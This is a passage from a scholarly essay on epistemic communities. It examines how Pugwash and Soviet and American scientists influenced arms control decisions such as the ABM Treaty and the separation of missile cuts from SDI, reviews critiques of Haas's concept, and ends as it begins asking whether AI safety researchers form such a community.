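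In 1993 Jeffrey Checkel, an American political scientist, offered an explanation that put more weight on domestic politics. He traced Gorbachev's general outlook to a Moscow institute for the study of the world economy, whose analysts had stopped treating every international question as part of the class struggle. They reached Gorbachev through two advisers, Alexander Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov. In later work Checkel argued that the ideas needed to change Soviet foreign policy had existed in Moscow since the 1960s, but Soviet institutions had kept them from the leadership. By the 1980s the crisis was deeper, and people with proposals were more likely to find a leader who wanted them.

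Risse-Kappen accepted most of this. He thought Soviet analysts had developed the new outlook largely by themselves, while the accompanying military proposals came from the West. On this view, foreign experts can supply specific proposals to a government that has already decided to change direction, but they have much less influence on that decision.

He was also reluctant to call the Soviet reformers an epistemic community. Their agreement came mostly from shared values, and their claims to knowledge made sense only to people who held those values. In Haas's terms, they shared principled beliefs, but it is doubtful whether they had standards of validity that an opponent in the General Staff would have recognised.

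### The paradox of the centralised state

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of Soviet policy from Khrushchev to the first years of Boris Yeltsin, concluded that foreign scientists and peace groups had at times been crucial in encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. The finding is surprising because the Soviet Union seems an unlikely place for foreign advice on nuclear weapons to have had influence. It was secretive and authoritarian, and its generals had nearly a monopoly on military information.

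His explanation was that the two hurdles vary separately. In a centralised state very few people can authorise a change of policy, and outsiders can seldom reach them. But an outsider who persuades the leader has little left to do, because no independent legislature, press or court can block the decision. Secrecy may even help the outsider, because it leaves the leader few people besides the generals to consult.

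The Soviet Union's participation in Pugwash shows how this worked. The Soviet Foreign Ministry at first preferred peace organisations that were openly friendly to communism. In a commentary for Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a volume of Pugwash history, Evangelista recounts that Khrushchev eventually overruled the ministry. Leo Szilard had convinced him, in person and by letter, that Pugwash was worth supporting. Szilard had also lobbied for years in Washington, where convincing one person was seldom enough.

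American scientists had easier access to their government, but it also put pressure on them. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, was hostile to Pugwash. Kennedy had sent greetings to earlier Pugwash conferences, but Bundy declined to have Johnson send one to the 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia. Bernard Feld, a physicist at MIT, responded to this pressure. He wrote to a colleague that he had taken a more "establishment" line than usual at the next conference, in Venice, because he thought people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test.

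One difficulty with this approach is that it can explain almost any outcome. A researcher can say that a Soviet leader was receptive if he adopted a foreign idea and unreceptive if he ignored it. To avoid this circular argument, the researcher needs evidence of what the leader wanted before the idea reached him. Risse-Kappen had some evidence of this for Gorbachev, but the evidence for Brezhnev and Kosygin is thinner. The two episodes that follow also differ considerably in how well each step is known. A step counts here as documented if records or witnesses show it, inferred if it only fits the circumstances, and disputed if scholars read the same evidence in opposite ways.

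### Missile defence, 1964–72

There is documented evidence that the American argument reached Soviet scientists. The first attempt to persuade them, at Udaipur, was met with laughter and visibly converted no one. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argued that Pugwash needed smaller and more effective forms of contact before its members could influence policy. He traced the idea of Paul Doty's study group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Doty led the American side from 1962, while the leading Soviet figures changed over the years.

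According to Kubbig, these discussions were only partly technical. The participants argued about whether a weapon would work, but also about whether anyone should want it and how the two countries meant to live with each other. He called Pugwash and the study group an epistemic community and credited them with "a radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position on missile defence.

This goes further than Adler's "switchboard". Part of the disagreement is about dates. The two sides had no common view of missile defence at Udaipur. If they shared causal beliefs about it by 1970, the meetings created a transnational community, which therefore cannot have been the source of the ideas.

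Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, probably did change his mind. Two American scientists who met him before and after a series of informal meetings in 1964 found him much more sympathetic by the end of the year. Accounts of his views vary, and the two Americans had been trying to persuade him, but his change of mind is documented, whereas that of Lev Artsimovich and most of the other Soviet scientists is largely inferred. Soviet participants did at least disagree among themselves. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against it.

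Conversations with Westerners are imperfect evidence of what these men said at home. In Kraft and Sachse's volume, the historian Fabian Lüscher uses the papers of the Soviet Pugwash committee to describe how, in the early years, they had to seem independent enough for Western scientists to take them seriously, but also repeat official policy fluently enough for the Communist Party to keep letting them travel. A friendly remark to an American over dinner helped the speaker seem independent whether or not it reflected his views.

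Their access to Soviet leaders is well documented. A handful of people made the decisions on missile defence, among them Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of a commission on arms control. The senior scientists had personal and institutional ties to several of them. Kosygin's daughter, Liudmila Gvishiani, a political scientist who specialised in the United States, attended several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Her husband Dzhermen, a senior official, knew many of the participants on both sides. Soviet officials also attended a session of Doty's study group in December 1967.

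Accounts of what the scientists did with this access rest mostly on inference. Nobody has produced minutes that show Artsimovich persuading Brezhnev. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of notes on a conversation with Evangelista while he was writing his book, records that he had worked in the Soviet archives and that they held less than one might hope. Soviet leaders took much of their advice on weapons orally and in secret, so the lack of written records is weak evidence against the scientists' influence and no evidence for it.

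Among the documents Evangelista did find, in Millionshchikov's papers, is a September 1972 draft report to the governing body of the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 15 years of Pugwash. It credits Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements: the ABM Treaty, the companion freeze on offensive missiles, the partial test ban, and the treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, weapons on the seabed and biological weapons. People have good reason to claim success when reporting to the body they answer to, and six agreements is a lot to claim, so the draft is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence. It is better evidence that, four months after the ABM Treaty, Soviet scientists thought it helped their standing in Moscow to have sided with the Americans who opposed missile defences.

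It is disputed whether Soviet leaders accepted the argument about stability. They used it in public and in private talks with American officials, which Evangelista took as a sign that somebody had made them familiar with it. But they could have known the argument without believing it, as could the Soviet analysts Adler cited.

### Soviet doubts that owed little to Pugwash

Some Soviet weapons scientists turned against missile defence without attending any conference. The most famous was Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and still worked at a secret weapons laboratory. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, he wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept the American offer of a mutual halt. He asked permission to publish an article making the case, and the party refused. In his memoirs he recalled that he and his colleagues at the laboratory had concluded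 that an attacker with comparable resources could always overcome a defence, and that building one would upset the strategic balance.

Sakharov's letter weakens the case for Pugwash because it shows that the argument was available in Moscow from people the state trusted with its most secret weapons. Evangelista answered that such critics had unusually independent minds, and that some of them had been reading American writers. The letter also supports Risse-Kappen and Checkel, because it shows that expertise and truth were not enough. One of the best-qualified men in the country gave the leadership advice that it would later see as right, but it ignored him and did not agree to talk about missile defences in the summer of 1967.

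Other changes in Moscow also support this view. The historian David Holloway found that Soviet planners had meant to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, but that during the 1960s they increasingly wanted forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. The argument about crisis stability makes much more sense to somebody who plans to retaliate than to somebody who plans to strike first. Scientists may have contributed to the shift. At an important meeting on offensive forces, Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued for concentrating on deterrence. But much of the impetus came from the military, which knew independently of Pugwash that its missiles were vulnerable.

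The engineers' difficulties also mattered. By the time the Soviet government stopped work on the Moscow system in 1970, its existing projects had fallen short of expectations, and internal reviewers had judged an effective defence unworkable. Soviet officials could have drawn the conclusion of Ruina's 1961 briefing from their own test results.

### Martin's assessment and the question of what would have happened anyway

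Rani Martin, a researcher interested in whether philanthropists should pay for Track II dialogues, examined Evangelista's case in 2022. She separated six claims people make in favour of such dialogues and asked how far the story of Pugwash and missile defence supports each one.

| Claim about Track II dialogues | Martin's verdict on the Pugwash case |
|---|---|
| They generate new policy ideas | No positive evidence |
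| They change what participants want their governments to do | Strong positive evidence |
| The participants would not have changed otherwise | Weak positive evidence |
| Participants pass ideas on to governments and so change policy | Weak positive evidence |
| They allow the two sides to share information and build relationships | None for sharing information, strong for building relationships |
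| They advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak positive evidence |

The first verdict fits Adler's account. On the third, Martin reasoned that a Soviet scientist's main alternative was to read American journals, which discussed missile defence in terms of American interests. At the meetings, an American could explain why a ban would be good for the Soviet Union, and could return to the subject several times with someone who had come to trust him.

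The fourth claim matters most, and Martin found two possibilities about equally likely. The Soviet leaders' technical advisers may all have lost faith in missile defence, in which case the leaders could have given up something they thought useless for an arms control success they badly wanted. Or, as Evangelista favoured, some advisers may still have hoped for an effective defence, in which case the scientists' warnings about stability were probably needed to persuade the Soviets to give it up. Martin nevertheless described the treaty as "a big win for Track II diplomacy".

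A critic of the assessment pointed out that these statements are hard to reconcile. If the leaders may well have agreed anyway, Pugwash perhaps raised the chances of a decision that was already likelier than not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were even odds, as Martin put it, that the leaders needed the argument about stability at all, and an even chance that, if they did, they would have heard it convincingly from somebody else, such as Sakharov's colleagues or the American negotiators. The probability that Pugwash made the difference would then be one in four. That might still be an excellent return on the cost of some conferences, but a historian would not say on that basis that Pugwash had brought about the treaty.

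Martin narrowed the claim in her reply to another critic, a doctoral student working on arms control. She thought that without Pugwash the Soviet side would not have proposed extensive limits itself or wanted them with any enthusiasm. But she did not think Pugwash had been necessary for the treaty, because hard bargaining might still have led Moscow to accept an American proposal for limits. This position is more defensible, and it allows for the missile bargaining that realists emphasise.

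The same critic worried that anyone who picks a case because it is famous for succeeding will overrate the method. Martin answered that she wanted to know how much a dialogue could achieve at its best, since a few large successes may account for most of the value. A famous case is a sensible choice for that purpose, but a funder can learn very little from it about what the next dialogue will achieve.

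Scholars who stress domestic politics also disagree about this episode. Risse-Kappen wrote that contacts between Western experts and Soviet analysts had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy before Gorbachev. Kubbig and Evangelista argued that such contacts had a large effect under Brezhnev. These views may both be right if the leader's wishes decide which ideas affect policy. Brezhnev wanted an agreement with the United States but did not want to rethink Soviet security from the beginning, so he could use the physicists' case against one kind of weapon but not the idea of common security.

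### Testing and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–87

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and foreign scientists soon had much more direct access to the Soviet leadership. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, was one of Gorbachev's advisers. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, were prominent in a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. Their best-known American partner was Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist.

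The participants have told much of this story themselves. Spencer's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* records a long conversation between Sagdeev and von Hippel, whom she introduces as counterparts. Three scientists who took part wrote Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. They date their involvement to the early 1980s, when tension was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis and the Reagan administration believed that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. These accounts document the contacts and friendships well, but participants who assess how much the friendships changed Soviet policy are judging their own work.

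In August 1985, on the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Western doctors, scientists and peace groups had been calling for a test ban, so Gorbachev's decision fits the view that they influenced him. But that is an inference, and not an especially strong one. Khrushchev had announced a unilateral halt in 1958, so Soviet officials had little need for foreigners to suggest one. The halt was also good publicity, though publicity alone is a weaker explanation for why Gorbachev extended it several times while the United States kept testing. Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

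The American government's main stated objection to a nuclear test ban was that nobody could verify it. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the principal test site of each country. Moscow had long refused to admit inspectors, but that summer it let American scientists, acting as private citizens, install instruments in Kazakhstan near the Soviet site, one of its most secret installations.

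This is the best-documented chain in either episode. Scientists devised the arrangement, Velikhov's Academy signed it, and the Americans could not have been there without the Soviet leadership's approval. A Soviet leader could let them in even though his generals disliked having foreigners near a test site. The claim that the stations also prepared Soviet officials for later inspections is an inference. Moscow accepted intrusive inspections in the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but by then it had several reasons to want that treaty.

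The same project went very differently in Washington. The scientists quickly won a hearing in Congress, and in 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to American tests. The Reagan administration, Republicans in Congress and leading Democrats such as Senator Sam Nunn then defeated the proposal. The scientists had the same evidence in both capitals, and the open American system was far easier to enter, but they achieved less there because they needed a lasting majority against a determined president. When they had a strong coalition, including Nunn and the European allies, they helped protect the ABM Treaty from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

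The most important of the three Soviet decisions concerned SDI. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles but made them conditional on confining SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit failed. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles without waiting for the dispute over SDI to end. That agreement became the December treaty. The Soviet Union continued to make cuts in long-range missiles conditional on limits on SDI until 1989.

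American and Soviet physicists had been supplying an argument for this step. They held that cheap countermeasures would defeat a space-based defence, much as Ruina had said of Nike-Zeus. If so, SDI was a poor reason to forgo missile cuts. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December, made the same argument at an international forum in Moscow two weeks before the announcement. He compared SDI to the Maginot Line. Velikhov and Sagdeev had studied countermeasures for years. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, named strategic defences and nuclear testing as two issues where a transnational community had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy.

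Documents show that the argument was circulating around Gorbachev, but its weight in his decision is disputed. Yakovlev recommended the separation in a memorandum of 25 February, after a visit to Moscow by Henry Kissinger, Cyrus Vance and other prominent Americans, and his reasoning was largely about politics in Washington. Opposition in Congress also made SDI look less threatening than it had at Reykjavik. Gorbachev could have dropped the link because physicists had convinced him that SDI would not work, or because the link was preventing an agreement he wanted. Both considerations favoured the same policy at the same time.

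Snyder (1988), writing while these events were going on, explained them without giving foreign scientists any role. Gorbachev wanted to rebuild the Soviet economy, which required more trade, lower military spending and calm relations with the West. He and his allies therefore put forward strategic ideas that suited their domestic programme. They could do so because the military was less powerful in the ruling coalition than it had once been. In this account, they still saw the United States as innately hostile, but thought that Soviet restraint and concessions could make it less aggressive.

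Snyder's explanation accounts well for Gorbachev's wish to spend less on weapons, but less well for the seismometers in Kazakhstan. A leader who only wanted a cheaper army could have gone back to the arms control of the 1970s, which relied on satellites for verification and put no foreigners on Soviet soil. Risse-Kappen thought that the new ideas both persuaded the leadership and justified what it already meant to do, and that nobody could separate the two effects. This view is about right for the separation of missile cuts from SDI, but it seems too cautious for the stations in Kazakhstan, because the scientists created an option that did not previously exist.

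The second half of Evangelista's paradox is his finding that, as the Soviet system opened up after 1989, foreign activists and their Soviet partners became freer to promote the policies they favoured but less effective in getting them carried out. The leader's agreement no longer settled a question, because elected legislatures, newspapers and the governments of the republics could all oppose it. At least one large exception is the closure of the test site in Kazakhstan that the American seismologists had come to monitor. A popular movement named after both the American and the Soviet test sites began campaigning against the tests there in 1989, and the republic's president closed the site in August 1991. Velikhov and his American colleagues had got instruments installed beside the site by convincing a few men in Moscow, whereas closing it took a mass movement in a much weaker state.

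## Objections to the concept and its method

Realists and students of domestic politics mostly accept that communities of experts exist, but argue about how much these communities achieve. Other critics object to the concept itself, or to how scholars look for examples of it.

### Science and politics made together

Haas described a process in which experts agree among themselves and then take their conclusions to governments. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of how societies produce and use science, thinks this order is misleading because people work out what is true about the world and how to govern it at the same time, which she calls co-production. A government decides which dangers to study, how much proof it needs and whose opinion counts as expert. Those decisions affect what the experts agree on, so their advice may partly reflect the government's own preferences.

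The regulation of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin is a difficult case for anyone who expects evidence to lead governments to agree. In the 1970s, American and British regulators looked at largely the same animal experiments. The Americans concluded that the chemicals probably caused cancer in people, while the British concluded that they probably did not. Haas cited a study of the case in a footnote when he acknowledged that states often react differently to the same evidence from specialists.

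Karen Litfin raised a related objection in her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994). Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2000) quotes her complaint that the approach neglects how scientific information often "simply rationalises or reinforces existing political conflicts". Litfin was writing about ozone, one of Haas's best cases. Scientists had warned that if the United States waited for proof, the damage in the meantime might be irreversible. The advice was sensible, but chemistry cannot determine how much an industry should lose to avoid a harm that may never happen. West European governments with large CFC producers faced the same uncertainty and preferred to wait.

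Two Scandinavian scholars, Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, tested the idea of co-production on the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, one of the most science-based agreements. They argued that the value of science to governments is a result of negotiation. The convention's history supports this quite well. In 1985 its members agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent each, a round number with little basis in ecology. Their next sulphur agreement, in 1994, used "critical loads", the amounts of acid that ecosystems can absorb without significant harm. Scientists could map these loads, but somebody had to decide which harm was significant, and negotiators liked the maps partly because they offered a fair way to divide the cuts. In a later paper, *Does science matter?* (2012), Lidskog and Sundqvist complained that researchers in different fields were still studying such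 agreements with little notice of each other's work.

Haas had anticipated much of this. He accepted that technical advice reflects the society it comes from, but he denied that all such advice shares the same bias or that the bias is permanent. He thought the specialists' claim to privileged knowledge was suspect but "not irrevocably flawed", and he suggested that researchers use the history of a discipline to judge how far its assumptions serve somebody's interests. This is a good reply on subjects such as sulphur and ozone, where measurements can show any of the parties to be wrong.

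That reply is weaker for nuclear strategy. Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025) is in effect a co-production argument about Adler's case, since Wilson holds that the policy of protecting American weapons came before the theory that justified it. Dunlop's survey of the field, *Epistemic Communities* (2011), also reports a study by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union depended partly on their country and on whether they leaned to the left or the right. Haas could say that his communities share values by definition, so he would expect like-minded scientists to group together. But if political values guide which causal beliefs experts adopt, their knowledge explains less of their advice than he thought.

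Jasanoff's idea of co-production also has a practical weakness. A historian who accepts that every consensus is partly political still has to find out how political a particular one was, and the idea provides no way to measure this. The historian will probably fall back on Haas's method of reading what the experts wrote before they had any influence.

### Studying only the successes

Dunlop found 638 works from 54 disciplines that cited Haas's 1992 essay. Few checked whether the experts shared the four kinds of belief in his definition. Most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy. She also thought that Haas's cases showed the most influence experts can have, and that scholars who expect similar results elsewhere will be disappointed.

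Studying only cases in which governments acted on expert agreement can make experts look more influential than they are. Suppose experts agree on 20 problems and governments act on five of them. A scholar who studies only those five will find a united group of experts behind every policy. But the experts succeeded only one time in four, and governments might have acted just as often on problems where experts were divided. To find out, someone would have to study the other 15 problems and a set of cases without expert agreement.

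A second mistake is to identify a community by its influence. If a historian lists as members the people whose ideas a government adopted, the community will have succeeded by definition.

The political scientist Olga Löblová looked for cases where epistemic communities had failed. Her doctoral dissertation, *Halted Diffusion* (2016), examined health technology assessment (HTA), the evaluation of drugs, devices and procedures to help governments decide what to pay for. HTA agencies had spread to most of Western Europe since the late 1980s, but not to most of Central and Eastern Europe, and Löblová used documents and 77 interviews to find out why. Poland and the Czech Republic both had a community of experts who wanted an agency. Poland set one up in 2005, while the Czech Republic debated the idea between 2011 and 2013 and then dropped it.

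In *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, Löblová (2018) breaks the experts' task into three steps: spreading their views, gaining access to decision makers, and convincing them. The Polish experts ran workshops and training for officials, and some then gained influence in the health ministry. They persuaded the minister that health technology assessment would solve two urgent problems: complying with a European directive on drug pricing and defining the basic package of publicly funded care. The Czech experts also influenced the debate, but the politicians in charge did not want their advice. Löblová concluded that complexity and uncertainty are not enough to give experts influence, because decision makers must also want expert input.

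This finding improves on the 1992 theory, but explaining influence by demand for advice can also be circular. Inferring that a minister wanted advice from the fact that the minister took it does not explain why the minister took it. Löblová at least interviewed people on both sides of a case in which advice was refused. However, she compared only two countries, and the Polish minister had to comply with a European directive.

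The dissertation also reports that hardly anyone had properly evaluated whether HTA improves health systems. Its advocates wanted governments to pay only for treatments backed by good evidence, but they had little such evidence for HTA itself. Löblová suspected that ministers listened to them mainly out of a wish to modernise.

Failure can also be temporary. In 2018 the European Union still had no law on joint HTA, despite decades of work by experts. Löblová listed several possible reasons: the experts might not have won over important member states, they might have faced rivals, the subject might have been too political, or nobody in power might have felt the need for them. A theory with so many explanations for failure is hard to refute. The Union adopted a regulation in 2021, so a study that had classified the case as a failure in 2018 would have needed revision.

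The arms control experts also failed at times, and these failures can usefully be compared with their success because the people and the period are the same. Many of the scientists who opposed missile defence also wanted to stop MIRV, the technology for putting multiple warheads on one missile. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both superpowers to suspend it. The Nixon administration began deploying MIRVs that June. The experts' theory was at least as clear about MIRVs as about missile defences, since a missile that can destroy several others makes a first strike more tempting. But the United States was ahead in MIRVs, and Congress was willing to pay for them. If the experts' arguments were about as good in both cases and their access was much the same, the difference in outcome must have come largely from what the government wanted.

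Adler could reply that he called the experts' ideas necessary for the ABM Treaty but never called them sufficient, so the failure over MIRVs doesn't contradict his claim. The failure does suggest that anyone who wants to predict when experts will succeed should start with what the government wants.

### Campaigners and voters

In a 1999 article, the British political scientist David Toke accused Haas of giving scientists too much credit at the expense of interest groups and social movements. He thought the ozone and whaling studies portrayed environmental groups mainly as amplifying what scientists had already discovered, as if the groups had no knowledge of their own. Toke blamed positivism for this, roughly the belief that the scientific method gives access to objective truth.

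Dunlop replied that Toke had misidentified the problem. Haas had said that expert knowledge was accepted belief, which might be wrong, and his idea of a community drew heavily on Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that scientists work within a shared outlook that evidence alone cannot overturn. But she agreed that Haas had no convincing account of how experts deal with other groups. She suggested that the cetologists, who lost influence over whaling in the 1970s, might have deliberately allied with the environmentalists who were gaining it. If they did, a scholar who studied only the experts would not notice the alliance.

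The whaling study is less open to Toke's criticism than he thought. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* treats the environmentalists as competitors of the biologists rather than as their assistants. His criticism applies better to the story of missile defence. Physicists had argued against it on technical grounds for years before the suburban protests began, and the Senate had still voted to fund it. Most of the protesters did not need a theory of crisis stability to object, but they gave senators a reason to listen to the physicists. Leaving the protesters out makes the experts look more persuasive than they were.

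Haas also anticipated a democratic objection. He cited critics who feared that handing decisions to specialists would shut the public out of power, and others who thought that specialists in one field, such as engineering, tend to neglect the social purpose of a decision. He did not really rebut them. His theory is about whether experts have influence, so someone can accept it and still wish they had less.

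The objection has some force in the nuclear case. Arms control experts advised governments to leave their own citizens undefended, and did much of this work in closed committees. Mikhail Millionshchikov joked at Udaipur that no government could win votes by refusing to protect its people, which was also a fair point about consent. Yet experts who disagree openly can give voters and legislators more control, as in 1969, when the scientists' public testimony helped Congress question a programme it might otherwise have left to the Pentagon.

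Löblová's *Shadow expertise* examines the alternative groups of advisers that formed in Britain and the Czech Republic during the COVID-19 pandemic. The best known in Britain was Independent SAGE, which David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, set up in May 2020. It broadcast its discussions while the official advisers met in private. Its members were experts who addressed the public directly, so they do not fit neatly into Haas's account, in which experts gain power mainly by getting close to officials.

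### How united a community must be

Haas required members to share beliefs and expected them to argue, but he didn't say how much agreement was enough. Adler counted strategists and scientists as one community even though they disagreed about disarmament and later about Safeguard. Without a standard for agreement, a scholar can ignore disagreements when a group succeeds and cite them as the reason when it fails.

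Mai'a Davis Cross dealt with this problem in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) by treating unity as a matter of degree. Her main hypothesis is that the more internally cohesive a community is, the more it will influence policy. She proposed four things to look at:

- how competitively members are selected, and how they are trained;
- how often they meet, and how much of that contact is informal;
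- whether they share professional norms, including procedures for reaching agreement;
- whether they have a common culture, meaning a sense of purpose and identity.

A community can be weak on some of these and still exist. Cross thought that people with strong social ties could overcome initial disagreements about substance. She also disputed that experts must wait for a crisis. In her view, uncertainty is normal in international politics, so experts are always at work and need to have earned a hearing before a crisis comes.

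Cross's other large change was to include professions that few scholars had considered, such as diplomats and soldiers. Her examples come from the European Union, where the generals and admirals on the military committee have similar training and careers and told her that they agreed easily. When a government sends one of them firm instructions that go against an existing consensus, he often skips the meeting and has a deputy read them out. Cross took this as a sign that the officers' loyalty to the group can compete with their loyalty to their governments. She also cited Nukhet Sandal's research on clergy in South Africa and Northern Ireland, who share rigorous training in interpreting religious texts.

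The wider definition still excludes some groups. In Cross's view, campaigners for a free Tibet do not qualify because a moral cause unites them rather than professional expertise. Her later article, *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, examines the European Defence Agency and the Union's intelligence analysis centre, and concludes that neither is an epistemic community even though both employ high-level security experts. These negative findings are valuable because they show that a scholar can apply the concept to a promising group and find that it does not fit.

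Researchers can measure a group's cohesion before they know whether it succeeded, which is an advantage, but the measure gives an odd result in the arms control case. The officers of the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, were selected and trained in similar ways, lived and worked together, and had a strong common culture. The physicists and economists who favoured arms control had different training and met mainly in summer studies and on committees. By Cross's measures the officers were the stronger community, and many of them wanted the nuclear superiority that arms controllers thought dangerous. Under her hypothesis, we would expect the officers to have had more influence. They did get accurate missiles with several warheads, but the government also signed the ABM Treaty. Cross allows that circumstances can make success harder for one group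 than another, so the case does not refute her hypothesis, but it shows that scholars cannot use cohesion to predict a result without knowing a lot about those circumstances.

Counting diplomats as members of epistemic communities also makes the concept less useful for distinguishing what experts contribute from ordinary diplomacy, which was one reason for having it. American and Soviet negotiators met in Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years before the 1972 agreements. If they came to share professional norms and a wish for a treaty, they may have been an epistemic community themselves, and the concept would then cover good diplomacy too.

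Cross thinks it makes little difference who brings the experts together, and she notes that the American government initially selected the experts Adler studied. Dunlop is more cautious and distinguishes communities that form by themselves from those that a government assembles, sometimes to justify a decision it has already made. This is a reasonable worry about people whom Washington had put on delegations and presidential committees. The best evidence that they were not chosen only to support the government's decisions is that the science advisers told President Johnson not to deploy the missile defence he later approved.

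### Two communities of nuclear experts

The arms controllers' rivals, who shared William Borden's view of the bomb as a usable weapon, also had recognised expertise. They included the physicist Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and later the strategist Colin Gray, co-author of the 1980 article "Victory Is Possible". The table simplifies both positions, but it shows that each group could meet Haas's definition.

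| Part of the definition | Advocates of arms control | Advocates of superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs | Preventing nuclear war comes first | The country must be able to defend itself and survive a war |
| Causal beliefs | Forces that threaten the enemy's means of retaliation make war more likely | Forces that can defeat the enemy make war less likely |
| Standards of validity | Engineering studies, game theory and calculations of nuclear exchanges | Engineering studies, war games, calculations of exchanges and Soviet military writing |
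| Policy enterprise | Protected forces and limits on missile defence | Accurate missiles, missile defence and shelters |

The two groups also gained power in similar ways. In 1976 opponents of détente founded the Committee on the Present Danger, which warned that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and made one of the committee's leaders, Paul Nitze, a chief negotiator. He put another, Eugene Rostow, in charge of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had given arms controllers a place in government under Kennedy.

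Haas expected experts to compete, and later scholars have described such contests. Jeremy Youde wrote about a "counter-epistemic community" in South Africa, whose members denied that HIV causes AIDS and had the sympathy of President Thabo Mbeki. But if two competing groups fit the definition of an epistemic community equally well, the existence of one cannot explain why its policy won.

Adler's answer is the stage he called selection, in which politicians choose among the available ideas. He never claimed that the arms controllers won because they were a community and their rivals were not. On this reading, the experts' contribution was to give Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon an alternative to both disarmament and superiority. That is a smaller claim than many people take from his article, and easier to defend. A president who had heard only from the Joint Chiefs and the disarmers would probably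 not have thought of leaving cities undefended on purpose. But a historian has to look at Congress, the budget and the Soviet build-up to explain why American leaders adopted the idea when they did.

Ronald Krebs, another critic whom Cross discusses, doubted that experts have much influence on the basic questions of international politics. He thought leaders consulted them on technical matters, such as the consequences of pollution, and made up their own minds about the rest. Missile defence raised both kinds of question. Whether radars could recognise decoys was a technical question, but whether the Soviet Union would feel threatened depended on what sort of country it was. The arms controllers, like the advocates of superiority, owed their standing mainly to their technical expertise and used it to speak about how the Soviet Union would react.

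### What could have made either side withdraw

Haas's withdrawal test requires evidence that could undermine the experts' causal beliefs, and no such evidence can arise against an untestable theory of nuclear war. Without it, an arms controller who would give way to such evidence behaves exactly like one who never would, for a whole career, and the same is true of advocates of superiority. The test therefore cannot show which of the two communities, if either, consisted of experts.

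Even good evidence does not always make people withdraw. Research could settle the dispute over AIDS in South Africa, and nearly every scientist thought it already had. Prominent denialists carried on, while a court ruling and a campaign by patients pushed the government towards providing treatment. Haas could say that the denialists had shown themselves to be advocates. But then the test classifies people only after the argument is over, which is too late for a minister who has to choose advisers during it.

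A more modest version of the test might still work, because the theory of stability, though untestable as a whole, depended on smaller claims that could be tested. One concerned whether a defence could protect the population. Jerome Wiesner gave up his belief in defence after studying that question for Eisenhower in 1957, which is the kind of behaviour Haas expected of an expert. Another was that each side's weapons programmes drive the other's. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling. If he was right, exaggerated fears of Soviet strength could hardly have been driving American spending upward. Some arms controllers disputed his figures, and few dropped the idea of an arms race.

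The record on missile defence is also mixed. Most of the scientists found other grounds for opposing Safeguard once its main task was to guard missile silos rather than cities. Supporters of missile defence changed their arguments at least as readily. They said at different times that it would defend against the Soviet Union, defend against China, protect missile silos and, after the Cold War, defend against small hostile states. Both sides behaved much like an interest group that has lost one argument and looks for another, although in both cases the weapons and the circumstances had really changed.

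Haas and Adler can answer that their theory was always about influence and does not need experts to be right or even open to correction. Cross takes this position when she writes that what matters is whether society recognises the experts' knowledge, whether or not anyone has proved it. Adler's history still stands on this answer, but Haas's distinction between epistemic communities and interest groups then depends on the members' credentials and sincerity, and Teller's credentials were as good as Wiesner's.

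## Whether AI safety researchers meet the definition

Jerome Wiesner and Edward Teller came from widely recognised professions, whereas AI safety has been a distinct field for little more than a decade and its members still disagree about what belongs in it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from a simple view on which the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, such as a study of racial bias in hiring software. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, to mean preventing catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause. This narrower group is more likely to meet Haas's definition, because the wider group includes people who reject the narrower group's central claims.

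### The case for calling them a community

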